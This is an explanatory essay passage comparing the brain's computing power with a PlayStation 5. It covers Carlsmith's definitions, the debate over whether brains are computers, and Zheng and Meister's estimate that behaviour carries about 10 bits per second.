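Carlsmith looked for a clear meaning of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" and found four kinds of candidate, none of which satisfied him. He judged them partly by a test that Christiano suggested, which is whether a definition gives the right answer for a machine whose speed we already know. A good definition should give 10^14 FLOP/s for a V100 graphics chip and 10.3 teraflops for a PlayStation 5.

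The simplest candidate definition of the brain's computing power is the minimum needed to do everything a brain does, by any method. Carlsmith sees some support for reading Moravec and Kurzweil this way. But studying brains or existing programs doesn't reveal this minimum, because it depends on the most efficient possible program for each task. The definition can also fail Christiano's test. If a PlayStation 5 is running an inefficient program, and a better one could do the same job with a thousandth of the arithmetic, the console's computing power under this definition is only 10 gigaflops.

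Adding the condition that the program must work in a brain-like way makes neuroscience more relevant, but someone then has to decide how close the resemblance must be. A program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, and use the most efficient method available for everything within each half. Few people would call that a simulation of a brain. A stricter rule might require the real wiring and realistic firing rates but not ion channels. Carlsmith sees no principled reason to draw the line there, and he admits that his probabilities for a model with a unit for every neuron depend on a somewhat arbitrary condition of this kind.

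If the program must run the same algorithm as the brain, meaning the same sequence of steps from input to output, the computing power it needs depends on the level at which those steps are described. Even a 6502 running the game Donkey Kong can be described at several levels. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form circuits that add, and the game uses those circuits to work out where a barrel should roll. Counting at the lowest level gives far too high an answer, as it did with the V100's transistors, while counting at the highest level can give too low an answer because it allows shortcuts that the chip doesn't take.

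Rosa Cao and Chris Eliasmith, two of the experts Carlsmith consulted, told him that no single description of how the brain works has a special claim to being right. Even if one did, neuroscientists might not recognise it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns in its activity, but these did not reveal how the chip processes information.

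Another approach is to consider only programs that somebody could actually produce. Carlsmith prefers to use the FLOP/s of the first human-built systems that match people, because this figure matters most for predicting when such systems will arrive. But the figure depends on what engineers happen to discover. If two companies reached the goal with software that needed different FLOP/s, this definition would give two figures for the same brain.

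The remaining candidates assign the brain a fixed computing power, like the figure on a console's specification sheet. One is the number of operations the brain performs each second, but an operation could mean the arrival of a spike or the opening of an ion channel, and channels open far more often than spikes arrive. "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it," Carlsmith writes. He finds it more promising to ask what a perfectly skilled programmer could get the machine to do. This gives the right answer for a PlayStation 5, since no programmer can get more arithmetic out of a chip than it performs.

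It is much less clear what programming a brain would mean. If the programmer can only talk to people and teach them, the answer depends on how people learn. If the programmer can rewire the neurons at will, the result may be a new machine built from the brain's parts.

### How much would be enough

Carlsmith therefore asks the weaker question of how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge across a river that already has a bridge. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough. A better design might need far fewer, but the builder can't find out how many by counting the old bricks. If the old bridge is steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is equivalent to, but the builder can still work out how many bricks would be enough to do the same job.

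An amount of computing power that is enough to do a brain's work isn't necessarily the minimum. It isn't an equivalent either, because if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, so are 10^16 and 10^20, and they can't all be the brain's computing power. Equivalence should also work in both directions. A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s and the right software could do a brain's work, but a person with pen and paper would multiply numbers 5 × 10^17 times more slowly than the computer.

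For some tasks, the computing power needed for a good model of the brain might be close to the minimum needed to do the task. This would be true if the brain used most of its resources on the task and did it by nearly the most efficient method possible, as Christiano expected it does for at least some tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this, and such tasks are hard to identify in advance. Chess once looked like one, until programmers found ways to play it with much less computation.

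The experts also started from different assumptions. Some started with a simple model of the brain that has had some success and asked for evidence that it needs more detail, while others started with the brain's full biological complexity and asked for evidence that a model can leave anything out. With so little evidence, the starting point can largely decide the estimate.

Carlsmith asks only about what a brain does with its inputs. He leaves out consciousness and whether a machine that copied someone's brain would be the same person. Pearson's forecast was about people surviving as computer programs, so computing power that is enough by Carlsmith's standard might not be enough for what Pearson forecast.

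### Is the brain a computer?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette disputes the comparison's premise that the brain is a computer. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), he defines a computer as something that can be programmed, and a program as a set of instructions that fully specifies in advance what the machine will do. He argues that brains don't meet this definition. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought they did, but he believed that a separate mind programs the brain, which few neuroscientists now accept.

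Brette rejects the view that the strengths of the synapses are a program that learning changes. A program needs a fixed machine to run on, Brette argues, whereas everything in a brain can change, including the cells themselves. The changes also follow biological rules, so the brain can't give itself just any program. A cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess. Someone who rewired its brain might make it play, but that person would be doing the programming. Carlsmith met the same difficulty when he tried to say what a skilled programmer could get a brain to do.

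Brette also distinguishes following a law from carrying out an algorithm. Planets obey the law of gravity, but they don't calculate their orbits step by step. Similarly, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how a neuron's voltage changes, and a computer can solve them in small steps, but the neuron doesn't. The estimate of 12,000 PlayStation 5s for those equations is based on a step of 0.1 milliseconds. Halving the step would double the number of consoles needed without changing anything about the neuron.

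The psychologist Robert Epstein, in *The empty brain*, goes further and denies that brains process information or store memories at all. He says that scientists will never find a copy of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a brain. This is probably true if he means something like a music file. But a person who can hum the symphony must differ physically from one who can't, and most neuroscientists call that difference a memory. The lack of a copy also doesn't distinguish brains from computers, since a language model running on an ordinary computer can recite a poem although its weights contain no line-by-line copy.

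On the other side, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues in his New York Times essay *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* that neural systems transform inputs into outputs, which is roughly what computers do. This description of computers seems too broad, since a piano also turns inputs into outputs.

Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on neuroscience and AI, think the two camps are using different definitions. Computer scientists use "computer" for any physical machinery that could in theory compute everything an algorithm can. This excludes a thrown ball, which can only trace the paths that balls take. The brain is literally a computer in this sense, because a person with pencil and paper could follow any program's instructions, given enough time. Most other people mean a manufactured device that carries out instructions in order and has separate memory and processor, and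 by that definition the brain is not a computer, or even much like one.

Richards and Lillicrap's clearest example is the same person with pencil and paper who manages 0.002 operations a second. So the most convincing argument that the brain is a computer also implies that it is an extremely slow one. Carlsmith's far higher range depends on what neurons do. Richards and Lillicrap also argue that real neural circuits can probably do anything artificial networks can, and that artificial networks can in theory compute anything computable. Brette replies that a large enough pile of electronic parts could also, in theory, become a circuit for any calculation, but it isn't a computer until something assembles the parts according to a user's instructions.

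Brette makes the stronger case in that exchange, but he is less convincing about whether people are computers. In 2022 he allowed that an educated person doing multiplication might literally be a computer in a trivial sense. In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), he denies that a brain or a person can literally be a computer, because neither is programmable. His earlier view seems right, since a person can follow a new list of instructions.

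To show that the brain is a computer in Brette's sense, someone would have to identify programs in it and a way to change them arbitrarily. To show that it runs algorithms, they would have to find the elementary operations that make up those algorithms. If they succeeded, they could count the operations, and the brain would have a speed in much the same sense that a chip does.

To defeat estimates like Carlsmith's, sceptics would have to find something people do that no amount of arithmetic can reproduce. Arguing that the brain isn't a computer is not enough, because the atmosphere isn't one either, and meteorologists can still work out how much computing power a forecast needs. Brette accepts that an algorithm can reproduce a relationship that a brain doesn't compute by algorithm, and Carlsmith needs no more than that. Brette says only that it isn't obvious that algorithms can capture all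 behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose and a few others have argued that human minds can do things that no algorithm can, but nobody has convincingly demonstrated it.

Brette's objection helps explain why a console has a figure for its computing power and a brain doesn't. In *Brains beyond computers* (2026), he stresses that nobody engineered living things. The designers of the PlayStation 5's chip decided what counts as one multiplication, then built the circuits so that small variations in heat or voltage wouldn't change the result. This lets anyone count multiplications and ignore the rest of the physics. No one designed the brain to separate its computation from the rest of its physics, so a researcher who counts spikes has to argue that they are the right thing to count.

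### Ten bits a second

One can avoid the question of how the brain works by measuring only what people do. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, got their figure of 10 bits of information a second this way. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A skilled typist writes 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, which gives

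2 words a second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits a second

Other tasks give similar results. One record holder for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Specifying one of its possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits a second. A champion memoriser of binary digits took in 5 bits a second. Zheng and Meister put expert players of Tetris and StarCraft at 7 and 10 bits a second respectively. Their full list runs from about 5 to 50, with reading and recognising objects near the top, so 10 is only a rough typical value.

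The senses take in far more. The 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total, while the optic nerve carries 100 million or fewer. Even when everything is measured in bits per second, the answer depends on where in the nervous system one measures. Zheng and Meister think the difference between the senses and behaviour, a factor of about 10^8, may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. It is partly explained by the fact that the senses handle many things at once, while people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

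Zheng and Meister also calculate that one neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person, assuming it fires a few spikes a second and each carries 2 bits. At Lennie's lower average of 0.16 spikes a second, about 30 neurons would match a person's rate, still a tiny share of the brain's 86 billion.

Meister told The New York Times (2024) that the result was "a bit of a counterweight to the endless hyperbole" about the brain's power. The PlayStation 5 that ran a language model at 20.9 tokens a second produced about 16 words a second. Counted in the same way as the typist's, that output is about 78 bits a second, as much as eight typists produce.

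But the amount of information a person produces is a poor guide to how much work the brain did to produce it. A chess player with 30 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits by choosing one, whether the player is a grandmaster or is picking at random. The information rate also depends on what counts as a different result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a key slightly harder adds no information to typing, because the text stays the same, whereas at a piano it changes the music. Zheng and Meister leave out activities such as dancing, where it is hard to say which differences matter.

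The table compares a brain with a PlayStation 5 by six measures.

| Measure | One brain | One PlayStation 5 | Brain in PlayStation 5 consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying long numbers | 0.002 a second | 10.3 trillion a second | 2 × 10^-16 |
| Power consumption | 20 watts | 200 watts | 0.1 |
| Information in written text | 10 bits a second | 78 bits a second | 0.13 |
| FLOP/s that are probably enough to match a brain | 10^15 | 1.03 × 10^13 | 97 |
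| Network links followed | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 a second | 9 × 10^10 a second | 200 to 7,100 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 100 TB | 16 GB | 6,250 |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of about 4 × 10^19. Better measurements wouldn't make them agree, because each row measures something different.

### What rough comparisons can rule out

The best defence of these comparisons is that they can still show some claims to be false, provided the person making them uses one meaning of "computing power" throughout. Rough estimates are enough to reject a claim that fails by a wide margin even on the assumptions most favourable to it.

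Sony's first PlayStation, from 1994, could not simulate a human brain spike by spike in real time. It ran about 30 million instructions a second, and the low estimate for the brain is 10^13 spikes arriving at synapses each second. Even at one instruction per spike, the console would be more than 300,000 times too slow. If the estimate were a hundred times too high, the console would still be more than 3,000 times too slow.

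The same reasoning applies to very high figures. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating all the brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, or about 4 × 10^16 PlayStation 5s. But the brain's energy supply makes it very unlikely that matching its abilities takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Markram's figure is more than 50 million times higher, so it wouldn't show that no computer will ever match a person, even if the energy limit were a thousand times too low.

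These estimates can't rule out that a small machine with better software could do what a person does. The first PlayStation is far too slow to simulate every spike, but it may not be too slow to do the same tasks by another method. Yudkowsky's claim about the 286 is about such other methods, so refuting it would require showing that no program could do those tasks on so little hardware.
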